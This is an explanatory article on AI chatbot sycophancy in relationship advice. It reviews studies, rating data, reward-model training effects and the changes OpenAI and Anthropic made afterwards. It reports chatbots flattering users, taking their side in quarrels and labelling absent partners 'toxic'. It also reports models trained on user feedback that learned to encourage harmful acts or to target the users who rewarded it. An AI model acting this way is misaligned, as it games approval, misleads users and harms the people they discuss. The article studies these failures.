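Marital trouble may also lead to the chats, since unhappy people have more reason to ask about their marriage, and someone who has privately decided to leave may want help putting the reasons into words. The other spouse may first learn of the unhappiness by finding the chats, and then blame them for it. In a custody dispute, a parent also has something to gain by saying that the other is under a chatbot's influence. Dupré's interviewees admitted to older problems too, from money and work stress to substance abuse and serious clashes over raising children.

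The Week reports that Divorce Online, a British service, had seen more divorce applications from clients who said that apps had created an "emotional or romantic attachment". Such an attachment may lead someone to leave a spouse even if the chatbot never criticised that spouse.

The reports also don't compare ChatGPT with the people users would otherwise have asked. A sister or best friend usually hears only one side too, and many would be quick to call a disappointing husband selfish. An anonymous forum might be harsher than either. ChatGPT differs in that it is available all night and can write, as one of Dupré's interviewees put it, "30 pages in a heartbeat". A friend may also know the husband, and has to face him again if the couple makes up.

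### What the replies have in common

These weaknesses matter less for the narrower question of how chatbots answer. The recording from the car, the documents Doe received and the husband's account of his own chats come from unconnected people, yet the chatbots' replies are strikingly similar.

In all three cases, the model restates the user's account in more formal language. Dupré noticed that ChatGPT's answers in the car mirrored the wording of the driver's prompts, with some therapeutic vocabulary added. The husband described a broken promise, and the chatbot recast it as a legal problem. ChatGPT arranged the grievances of Doe's former boyfriend into tables of scores. A user can easily mistake such a reply for independent confirmation because it adds terms and structure, but it contains no new information about the other person.

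The replies also turn particular actions into traits or diagnoses. They called the wife's purchase "manipulative", a request not to argue in front of children "avoidance", and Doe's attempts to get her former boyfriend help "weaponized concern". Emma Bowman, who tried ChatGPT as a couple's counsellor with her partner and wrote about it for NPR, noticed a milder form of this. She wrote that it had defused some disagreements and given valid analysis, but that it "could be hasty to choose sides" and "often decided too quickly that something was a pattern". Her remark carries more weight than most because she wasn't involved in a lawsuit or divorce, her partner also took part, and she liked much of the advice.

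A label like this is harder to answer than a complaint about one event. A husband can apologise for forgetting an anniversary, but if ChatGPT has told his wife that he is manipulative, the apology may look like more manipulation. The lawsuits suggest that relatives' concern can also be held against them. Brooks's family worried about him, and ChatGPT allegedly treated this as a sign that they could not understand his ideas. If the woman in the invented case pasted in a message from her sister, who was worried about the hours she spent with ChatGPT, a model with this habit would treat it as another reason to cut her sister off.

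## Do users' ratings reward advice that takes their side?

In its postmortem, OpenAI wrote that users' ratings can favour more agreeable replies, but it published no ratings to support this. Ratings can explain why a chatbot backs a wife against her husband only if people rate replies that take their side above other replies, the score used in training reflects that preference, and training on that score makes such replies more common. Researchers have studied each of these steps, though usually on different models, and none of the studies below used the April update.

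### How often do models side with the user?

Cheng and colleagues, who introduced the term social sycophancy, compared advice from 11 AI models, including GPT-4o, with advice from people. Their March 2026 article in *Science* covers 11,587 prompts. Another model checked whether each reply explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of the replies that took a position, and the models' average rate was 48% higher. Many of the models' replies took no explicit position, so the typical model's rate is based on about 885 of the 3,027 questions.

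The most relevant test for quarrels used posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts in which readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models still endorsed the writer's conduct in 51% of cases on average. The models and the readers had the same one-sided account, so a lack of information about the other person doesn't explain the difference.

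But a model that guessed at random would also clear about half of these writers. To tell leniency from poor judgement, researchers also need posts where readers sided with the writer. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 2,000 posts of each kind. When GPT-4o had to give only a verdict, it cleared 52% of the writers whom readers had blamed and blamed 5% of those whom readers had cleared, so its mistakes heavily favoured the user. In longer replies the two rates were closer, at 36% and 21%, partly because the researchers counted any mention of wrongdoing as blame. They used GPT-4o through OpenAI's service for developers, so these figures may not match any version in ChatGPT.

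The models' leniency also varied with whom the writer mentioned. In posts where readers had blamed the writer, the models were more likely than average to agree if the post mentioned a wife or girlfriend, and more likely to clear the writer if it mentioned a husband, boyfriend or mother. The researchers suspect that the models rely on gendered assumptions about who is usually to blame.

### What one-sided advice does to a quarrel

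Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. The first version of the paper, from October 2025, included only two of them. In the most realistic experiment, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that endorsed their conduct or one that disapproved of it. They had checked that the endorsing chatbot sided with users about as often as leading commercial models did.

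In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from Reddit. In all four, Reddit readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Each participant read a single reply that either sided with the writer or said the writer was in the wrong. One experiment also compared a warm, human style with a neutral, machine-like one. In the other, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had.

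All the effects in this table are estimated differences, on a seven-point scale, between people who received endorsement and people who received disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Felt in the right | Willing to repair | Quality of the reply | Would ask again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, style varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, stated source varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
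| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

"Willing to repair" covers apologising, taking the initiative to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. In the live chat, the endorsing chatbot reduced this willingness by about 10%. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. In these letters, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. The letters are the study's closest measure of an effect on the absent person, because they contain what that person would have read.

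The endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This may be why they made people less willing to make up, but Cheng and colleagues found the pattern in an exploratory analysis and did not test its effect separately. They could test it with replies that endorse the user but also describe how things may have looked to the other person.

Changing the chatbot's tone would probably not solve the problem, because warm and neutral replies had much the same effect on how right people felt and on their willingness to repair the relationship. When people were told that an AI rather than a human had written the reply, they trusted the adviser less and rated the advice lower, but it influenced them just as much. The effect was stronger among those who considered the adviser objective, and participants often described the chatbot that took their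 side as "objective" or "fair".

The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from endorsement making people more stubborn and how much from disapproval making them more contrite. They measured intentions right after one conversation, and nobody contacted the other people in the disputes. For the live chats, the researchers asked for fairly minor, ambiguous conflicts, and no outsider judged who had been right, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined disputes avoid this problem because readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in each one, but participants in those had no relationship at stake.

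### How strongly do people prefer it?

Participants in all three experiments rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher. They also trusted the endorsing chatbot's competence and integrity more, and were about 13% more willing to return to it. The researchers assigned the replies at random, so the preference can't be due to more satisfied people choosing a more agreeable chatbot.

Still, the preference is modest. In the live chats, endorsement raised the quality rating by 0.46 points, less than half its effect on how right people felt. The article's 95% confidence interval of 0.27 to 0.66 implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points in individual ratings. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a random person from the endorsed group would give a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no preference.

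The figure is almost the same in other data. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, both replies were equally agreeable in 51.8% of comparisons. The more agreeable reply won in 28.4% and lost in 19.8%, so it won 59% of the comparisons in which the two differed. The figure is also 59% in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's published set of crowdworker choices. These datasets cover many subjects, so the match with the live chats about conflicts is partly a coincidence. But it suggests that people prefer agreement fairly consistently and not very strongly.

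### Verdicts and scripts in real conversations

The experiments created one-sided advice on purpose. To see how such advice arises in ordinary use, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will lead users to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, graded each kind of risk as none, mild, moderate or severe.

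Severe risk of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of moderate or severe risk, at about 8%, compared with about 5% for health and less than 1% for software. Anthropic's summary of the research shows a slightly higher figure for relationships, about 9.5%.

Many of the risky conversations were about other people. The false beliefs users risked forming were most often about what another person thought or felt, usually because Claude validated the user's own interpretation. The moral judgements they risked adopting from Claude were most often about somebody's character. In one group of conversations about romantic relationships, Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave or block them. Users asked for these verdicts with questions such as "am I wrong" and rarely disputed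 the answers.

Claude also wrote complete messages for users to send, including breakup messages, sometimes with instructions on when to send them. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 instances in which people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached to partners, former partners or relatives. Many regretted it at once, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Some messages worsened conflict or led the other person to block the user. In about 50 other instances, people came to believe something false and appeared to act on it, sometimes by ending a relationship. Most of them went on believing it. To protect users' privacy, a model summarised these conversations, and its quotations illustrate what people said but not in their exact words.

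The 8% figure doesn't measure how often Claude gave bad advice about partners, because a conversation can count as risky if the user keeps asking for moral verdicts, even when every verdict is right. The most vulnerable users included people living with domestic violence, for whom "you must leave" may have been sound advice. The grading is also fairly loose. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the model's grades fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so that leaves room for a good deal of disagreement.

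The study may also miss some of the worst cases for the person the user is discussing. Before grading, the researchers removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, because they did not want to treat helping such users as empowerment. The results would therefore exclude a man who openly planned to harass a former girlfriend, even if Claude encouraged him. The researchers list harm that users may do to others through AI as a subject for future work.

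### What do people's thumbs reward?

Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average, and this pattern was consistent across subjects. These ratings are the closest public evidence to the signal OpenAI added in April 2025, because they come from ordinary users clicking the same kind of button.

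The share of thumbs-up fell well below average, however, when a conversation contained signs that Claude had led users to do something, or adopt a moral judgement, that went against their own values. It stayed above average when the signs were of a false belief instead. A husband who regrets sending a harsh message may come back and click thumbs-down, but he has no reason to be dissatisfied if he still wrongly believes the chatbot's claim that his wife despises him.

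The fall in ratings is less reassuring than it seems, because the researchers often identified these cases by expressions of regret in the same conversation. Someone who writes "I regretted it instantly" is unlikely to click thumbs-up. Most people who regret a message will never return to the chat to say so, and a company that trains on their earlier clicks will treat the advice as successful.

Users may also give high ratings because a reply helped them. People who can't find the words for a painful message may be grateful for a draft, and someone who asks for an opinion may like getting a clear one. Sharma and colleagues could not compare these ratings with ratings of a different reply to the same request, so they can't tell whether users liked firm answers or favourable ones. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues help separate the two, because both of their chatbots took a definite position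 and participants preferred the one that took their side.

People who click are also unusual, and Anthropic thinks they are more likely to rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad. In the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe risk rose over the year, particularly from about June 2025. The researchers could not tell whether Claude, its users or the people who chose to click had changed. These problems make the ratings a poor guide to what most users want. They matter less for predicting the effect of training on clicks, because a reward built from clicks also reflects only the people who click.

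Claude's ratings cannot show how people rated GPT-4o, because the two models answer differently and attract different users, and a thumbs-up for Claude depends partly on what its users have come to expect. The direction of the preference may be the same for GPT-4o, since it also appeared with the specially built chatbots in the experiments and with the many models in Chatbot Arena. Only OpenAI could know how much more often ChatGPT's users approved of one-sided advice.

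### Does the reward score pick up the preference?

Users' preferences affect a model's training only if they are reflected in the reward. According to Shapira and colleagues, the 2023 paper *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* found that people were more likely to choose a reply that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Later studies have had more mixed results, especially in personal advice.

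In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng and colleagues examined 1,404 requests for personal advice from three datasets in which people compared pairs of replies. The preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect, hedging language. But they were no more likely than the rejected ones to accept the user's framing, such as assuming that a "difficult coworker" really is difficult, which is the measure closest to believing one side of a quarrel. Raters may have had little choice, since they can't prefer a reply that questions the framing if both replies accept it. In the same paper, the eight models accepted the user's framing in 90% of replies to a different set of personal questions, compared with 60% for people.

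Bhattacharjee and colleagues grouped the comparisons by the kind of claim the user had made. The figures below show, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable reply won than lost.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

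The middle row, on contested moral questions, is probably the best guide to ordinary quarrels, which seldom have a settled answer. In HH-RLHF, people favoured agreement on these questions about as much as agreement with true statements of fact, and in Chatbot Arena they favoured it more. A preference model trained on such choices could easily learn to treat agreement as good in itself, because raters who reward it are usually right to.

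Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries, shows a much weaker preference for agreement on moral questions. It was designed to study differences in people's values, which may have led raters to consider more than which reply they liked. So a company can reduce the bias by changing whom it asks and how. But users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are more like Chatbot Arena's votes, which showed the strongest preference for agreement.

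Even when most raters prefer agreement, the learned reward may not favour it. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in the Bradley-Terry model, the outcome depends on the average log-odds, where the log-odds is the logarithm of the chance that the agreeing reply wins divided by the chance that it loses. Suppose raters compare an agreeing reply with a correcting one in each of ten pairs. In nine pairs, 60% of raters choose the agreeing reply. In the tenth, the agreeing reply is appalling and only 1% choose it. The agreeing replies win 54% of all votes. But each of the nine wins adds only 0.41 to the sum of the log-odds and the one loss subtracts 4.60, so the total is about −0.9 and the reward favours correction. Crude flattery that disgusts people could therefore lose out, but one-sided advice that merely sounds supportive would rarely lose by such a wide margin.

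Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model of the kind developers use, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to pick the best reply from larger and larger groups. The share of disempowering replies among its picks barely changed as the groups grew, so the model neither favoured nor penalised them much. It was therefore less biased than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it did not correct the problem.

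The test has two weaknesses: the conversations were artificial, and the grader's verdict sometimes changed because a reply added a phrase such as "but you know best". If OpenAI's primary reward signal behaved similarly, it would have rewarded one-sided and balanced advice almost equally. It would then have done little to counteract a new signal based on clicks on this subject, even one with a low weight.

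### How training magnifies a weak preference

Training can turn a 59% preference among users into a much stronger bias in the model. In the Bradley-Terry model, a reply that wins 59% of the time scores about 0.36 higher than its rival. If a chatbot starts out equally likely to give a one-sided or a balanced reply, and a developer trains it only on this score, using the standard formula with a weak penalty for change (β = 0.1), the odds of the one-sided reply rise to e^3.6, or about 37 to 1. The chatbot then gives that reply 97% of the time. If the score makes up only 30% of the reward and the rest favors neither reply, the figure is still about 75%. With a much stronger penalty (β = 1) and the score as the whole reward, it would be only 59%, so the size of the effect depends on the assumed settings.

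Experiments confirm that training on approval can have large effects. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, steal or use violence, and approved of replies that supported the idea. The original model had almost always answered responsibly, but within a few rounds of training it learned to encourage these users.

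The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background information and gave them that encouragement, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. If this happened with advice about partners, a chatbot could be fair to most people and one-sided with the few who reward one-sided advice. A developer looking only at average behaviour would probably miss this. When the researchers gave the trained models the published sycophancy tests from 2023, the scores often barely changed, and they didn't change at all when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement.

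The harmful behaviour was also hard to prevent. Adding examples from standard safety training did little to reduce it, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Adding them did improve the chatbots' scores on safety tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better, but in some settings the chatbots then learned subtler ways to win approval.

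The users in this experiment were simulated, and the researchers decided in advance which of them would reward bad advice. The experiment therefore shows what training on biased ratings does to a model, but provides no evidence that real ratings are biased in this way. The researchers argue that a very small minority of such users is enough to produce harmful behavior, and that training a harmful chatbot on real people would be expensive and perhaps unethical. Sharma and colleagues' later study of real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings provides some of the missing evidence, since it found that users do approve of some advice that puts them at risk. But real ratings are noisier than simulated ones and might be harder for a model to exploit.

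Later research has found smaller effects under less artificial conditions. Shapira and colleagues sorted factual questions, each with a wrong answer suggested by the user, by whether a public reward model gave higher scores to replies that agreed with the user or replies that corrected them. They then used the reward model to choose the best of several replies from a chatbot. As the number of options grew, the chosen replies became more sycophantic on questions where the model scored agreement higher, and less sycophantic on the others. The reward model's bias thus predicted the direction of the change, at least for questions of fact.

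Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that training can produce the same bias without users' ratings. They had an AI judge score replies for qualities such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and used the scores to train Llama 3.2 3B, another small Meta model. One of the judge's scoring guides, which an AI had written without instructions about sycophancy, rewarded replies that "validate" users' views. For each of 20 qualities, they compared a model trained to show it with one trained to show its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the qualities agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies on average, compared with 36.9% for the models trained to show the opposites. For supportiveness, the gap was about six points, twice the average.

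The researchers had deliberately picked qualities likely to encourage sycophancy, and 20 randomly chosen qualities had mixed effects. Still, the average gap grew throughout training, from about a third of a point after ten steps to three points at the end. A company that stopped using clicks but told its own graders to reward supportive advice might therefore still have part of the problem.

### How firm is each step?

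The best-supported claim is that people prefer advice that takes their side. In a randomized experiment, Cheng and colleagues showed that people rate a chatbot higher when it sides with them in a conflict. Thumbs ratings for Claude and votes in Chatbot Arena also suggest this preference. But everyone in the experiment was in the United States, and people elsewhere may expect different things from an adviser.

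The evidence that this preference reaches the reward is weaker and depends on how a company collects its ratings. Raters in Community Alignment hardly favoured agreement, and Anthropic's preference model was close to neutral. A reward built directly from users' clicks reflects their preference much more directly, because the only step in between is the company's method of converting that preference into a score. OpenAI's claim that feedback can favour agreeable replies is therefore well founded for the signal it added, although nobody outside the company has examined that signal.

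Researchers have shown that training on a biased reward makes a model more sycophantic, but only in experiments that used factual questions, simulated users or AI judges. Han and colleagues' trial at Meta used real users' reactions but did not test for one-sided advice.

A company could test this directly by adding a set of disputes to that trial's design. It would train two copies of a model that differed only in the weight given to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then ask both copies about each dispute from each person's side. If the copy trained with more weight on ratings more often told both people they were right, the ratings would be the cause. Only a company with many ratings from its own users could run this experiment, and none has published one.

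## Did the changes made afterwards remove the incentive?

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let bad behaviour block a launch. Over the next eighteen months it wrote rules on personal advice, trained GPT-4o's replacement to be less sycophantic and widened its safety tests, mainly to cover harms to the user. ChatGPT probably became less sycophantic overall, although OpenAI has published no figures for advice about other people. The commercial reason to please users changed much less, and within months of the rollback OpenAI was worrying that its safer model did not appeal to people enough.

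### What should ChatGPT tell someone who asks about a breakup?

OpenAI announced its first specific rule on advice about other people on 4 August 2025, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. It wrote that when a user asks something like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", "ChatGPT shouldn't give you an ..." but should help the user think by asking questions and weighing pros and cons. OpenAI described this as new behaviour for "high-stakes personal decisions" that was "rolling out soon".

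If the model had followed this rule in April, it would not have told the Reddit user's friend to break up. The rule also makes sense for a model that has heard only one side. But OpenAI justified it by the user's right to decide, writing that ChatGPT should be "guiding—not deciding" when people face personal challenges. The boyfriend's side comes up only if the user or the model happens to raise it. A list of pros and cons can still be one-sided if every item comes from the user's account. If the model asks "What would your life be like without his constant criticism?", it avoids answering her question but still accepts that he criticises her constantly.

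In the same post, OpenAI set itself a test: "if someone we love turned to ChatGPT for support, would we feel reassured?" For advice about a quarrel, a harder test would be whether we would feel reassured if a stranger asked ChatGPT about someone we love.

The version of the *Model Spec* that OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October covers the breakup question under a rule headed "Respect real-world ties", which neither users nor developers can override. In one example, a user is no longer sure she likes a man and asks whether to leave him. The approved reply tells her that only she can decide and asks when her feelings began to change. OpenAI marked a reply beginning "Honestly? Yes" as a violation because it "answers the question for the user".

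Another example under this rule is closer to the missed birthday party. A user is thinking of dropping all their friends because "they never understand me anyway". In the approved reply, the model acknowledges the hurt, points out that friends who don't understand may still care, and suggests telling them how the user feels. That gives the friends some benefit of the doubt. But OpenAI wrote the rule mainly to stop a chatbot from replacing human company, and in the bad reply the model invites the user to rely on "what you already have here with me". Suppose a model told the woman to drop her sister and spend more time with her cousins. That advice would be unfair to the sister, but it would not clearly break a rule about keeping people connected to the wider world.

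One of OpenAI's examples protected an absent person more directly. A user writes, "I hate my coworker. He types so slow." The approved reply sympathises with the user's frustration, while the reply marked as a violation joins in mocking the coworker. The example illustrates a rule against gratuitous abuse, and users can turn that rule off by asking for insults. The examples under "Don't be sycophantic" still did not include a quarrel.

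A year later, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated 29 October 2026, OpenAI explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. It may take a side when asked, but should otherwise approach questions objectively.

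Care is the value most relevant to people outside the conversation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it includes attending to "the circumstances of those affected". Advice to end a relationship with a sister or boyfriend affects that person too. But the phrase is so general that whoever turns it into training data has to decide much of what it means, and a grader could satisfy it by considering only the user.

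Mowshowitz (2026) quotes another passage that closely fits the April update in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. In that passage, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and gives the example of a user who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model can help the user reflect, but it must not treat its guess about what they will later want as a decision they have already made.

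In the quoted passage, the reason to pause over an angry email is that the sender may regret it. If the sender would never regret it, only the more general values of care and harm minimisation would give the model a reason to mention the recipient.

The new version also covers the use of past chats and stored memories. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the model should adjust to what it knows about a user without overgeneralising. This guidance would be hard to apply to a stored note that the woman's sister is unreliable, based only on the woman's own complaints. Mowshowitz found the new *Model Spec* similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. He also complained that many of the added examples have obvious answers and do not teach a model how to handle difficult cases, which quarrels described by one side usually are.

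These rules are more relevant to advice about other people than the ones OpenAI had in April 2025, but they describe how OpenAI wants ChatGPT to behave and aren't evidence of how it does. According to Constantin, OpenAI conceded in October 2026 that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

### How much less sycophantic was GPT-5?

GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model on 7 August 2025, three days after the post about breakups. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, explains that the company trained GPT-5 against sycophancy by scoring its replies in conversations that resembled real use and using the score as a reward signal. OpenAI had added a reward for users' approval in April, and it was now also penalising one way a model can win that approval.

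OpenAI did not say whether users' clicks were still part of the reward. It had written three days earlier only that it had "changed how we use feedback". It published these results:

| Measurement | GPT-4o | GPT-5, fast model | GPT-5, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline score (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
| Early live use, free users | Baseline | 69% lower | Not given |
| Early live use, paying users | Baseline | 75% lower | Not given |

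The fast model answers most questions, and the reasoning model answers harder ones. OpenAI measured the offline score on a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and might prompt a bad reply. The live figures come from random samples of replies in early A/B tests.

OpenAI says the offline scores reflect "the level of sycophancy", so GPT-4o's score doesn't necessarily mean that 14.5% of its replies were sycophantic. The live figures describe how often sycophancy occurred, but only relative to GPT-4o. A 69% fall could be from 10% of replies to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%.

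OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the most recent GPT-4o more than three months after withdrawing the April update, so the improvement went beyond undoing that update. GPT-4o's offline sycophancy score was still nearly three times GPT-5's, which gives some idea of how much sycophancy remained after the rollback.

OpenAI did not name any test about quarrels, breakups or families, and it did not break down its sycophancy results by subject. Messages that resemble ordinary traffic would presumably include some disputes, but the average sycophancy rate could fall a long way without any improvement in those. In an invented example, 2% of replies are about disputes and 25% of those are sycophantic, compared with 5% of all other replies, so the overall rate is 5.4%. If the rate outside disputes fell to 1.2% and the rate in disputes stayed at 25%, the overall rate would fall by 69%, to about 1.7%.

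The result also depends on which sycophantic replies the grader can detect. Adler had warned that training against sycophancy might teach a model to avoid it only when it is obvious, and the earlier example of the two replies about the sister shows how this could happen. With all three changes included, about 65% of the model's replies were one-sided. Suppose OpenAI then subtracted 0.2 from the reward of every reply that its grader flagged as sycophantic. If the grader flagged all the one-sided replies, their share would fall to about 20%. If it flagged only three in ten, perhaps those with the crudest praise, the share would fall only to about 57%, and nearly all the remaining one-sided replies would be ones the grader misses.

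If the company then measured its progress with the same grader, the results would look excellent, because the share of all replies flagged would fall from about 19% before the penalty to about 3% afterwards. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's grader may be much better than the one in this example. But OpenAI has not published how well its grader identifies one-sided advice, and the company used a sycophancy score in training before reporting sycophancy scores as results.

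Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe GPT-5 as less validating than GPT-4o and more willing to push back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, worked with psychiatrists at Stanford to compare the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. But Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, said GPT-5 could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards in long conversations more reliable.

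That weakness could matter for couples too. The wives and husbands in Dupré's article described weeks of complaints, and each reply might look reasonable on its own. But Vasan's group was testing for signs of illness in the user, and a model can get better at detecting mania without becoming fairer to a healthy user's husband.

### What did OpenAI start testing for?

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI mainly concluded from the April episode that it urgently needed tests for sycophancy. By August it had an offline test and a way to measure sycophancy in live traffic, which was a clear improvement on April.

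The next round of work was about users in distress. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its default model, updated with help from more than 170 mental health experts, gave 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of the behaviour the company wanted. According to a related OpenAI post, the work covered psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on AI. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models.

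These are serious dangers, and such tests might have helped some of the people in the lawsuits. But the tests all concern the user's condition. A woman who is angry with her husband but mentally well and not unusually attached to ChatGPT would not trigger any of them, however unfairly the model described him.

OpenAI had acknowledged in the system card that emotional dependency was hard to measure, partly because it seemed rare. One-sided advice may be much more common, so examples should be easier to find. But testers would find them hard to judge, because the conversation doesn't contain the other person's account.

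OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) introduced Model Spec Evals, a set of tests that use short scenarios to cover as many of the *Model Spec*'s statements as possible with a small number of examples. OpenAI also mentions more targeted tests of sycophancy. Publishing the scenarios helps outsiders see what the company checks. But because OpenAI derives them from the *Model Spec*, they can test fairness to an absent person only as far as the *Model Spec* requires it. The phrase about "those affected" that OpenAI adopted in October 2026 could support such a test.

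### What happened when Anthropic trained against it?

Anthropic addressed relationship advice more directly. In a 2026 study of requests for guidance, it measured sycophancy separately for each subject and found it in 25% of conversations about relationships. The rate for spirituality was higher, at 38%, but far fewer people asked about that, and relationships accounted for about a third of all the sycophantic conversations. Anthropic then trained its next models on relationship advice.

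Anthropic attributes part of the problem to users arguing back. It thinks Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic makes it hard for the model to stay neutral when a user objects and the model has only the user's side of the story.

The published figures suggest that more frequent pushback explains little of the gap. Pushback was six percentage points more common in relationship conversations than elsewhere, and sycophancy was nine points more common when users pushed back. Together, these differences would raise the rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations by only about half a point, but that rate was sixteen points above the overall average. Pushback may have a stronger effect when the subject is a partner, but most of the gap probably has another cause, and the user's one-sided account is the obvious candidate.

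To train its next models, Anthropic wrote artificial conversations about relationships. It based them on what users do in real conversations that end in sycophancy, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying large amounts of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's constitution, the company's published statement of how the model should behave.

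This method leaves the user's approval out of the grade, which removes the most direct incentive to take the user's side. But the grader is a copy of Claude, so it may share the habits it is supposed to correct. If both copies tend to treat a well-written complaint as true, the grader will not mark the other copy down for doing so.

Anthropic then ran what it calls a stress test. It collected real conversations that users had shared through its feedback buttons and in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. It gave a new model the first part of each conversation, presenting the earlier replies as the new model's own. Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation, so this makes it harder for the new model to give a more balanced answer.

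On a deliberately difficult test made from past failures, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in relationship conversations half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Its rate also fell on other kinds of guidance, and another new model, Claude Mythos Preview, improved too. Results on such a test do not mean that the rate in everyday conversations fell from 25% to 12.5%.

In one example of the improvement Anthropic found, a user asked whether their texts to someone were anxious and clingy. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 used what the user had told it without simply adopting the answer they wanted. It explained that the texts themselves were not clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

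Anthropic says it cannot tell how much the new training data contributed, because many things change between one model and the next and it had no otherwise identical model trained without that data. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did the grading, and people checked only a small subset of the results.

The study also provides little information about the people users were discussing. Anthropic's stated aim was to protect its users' wellbeing, and it had only their conversations to study. Its definition of sycophancy still gives other people some protection, because it includes overconfident verdicts based on one side of a story, such as agreeing that a partner is "definitely gaslighting" the user. A model that stops giving such verdicts will be fairer to partners, even if the company's reason for the change is that the verdicts are bad for users. OpenAI could publish the same breakdown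 by subject for ChatGPT, which would show more clearly than another overall score whether its advice about partners has improved.

### The users who missed GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu, and many users immediately objected. Surge AI, which uses human raters to evaluate models, describes complaints that GPT-5 was stiff and robotic and that GPT-4o had been more personable and engaging. Some people told Hill and Valentino-DeVries or wrote online that they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users within days, then removed it for good about six months later, in February 2026.

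It is hard to tell whether these users were complaining about a loss of warmth, a loss of agreement, or changes in style that have nothing to do with advice. Warmth and agreement are different things, and Cheng and colleagues found that a one-sided reply had much the same influence on people whether its tone was warm or neutral. A model can be affectionate with the woman in the invented case and still tell her that it doesn't know why her sister stayed away. But someone whose chatbot has always agreed with her may well take its first disagreement for coldness.

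The complaints offer some support for OpenAI's claim that the model had changed. They also show that the change hurt the company by displeasing some users. In April 2025 users had complained that ChatGPT flattered them too much, and in August users complained that it had become too cold. Each group was probably a minority of users, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to satisfy both.

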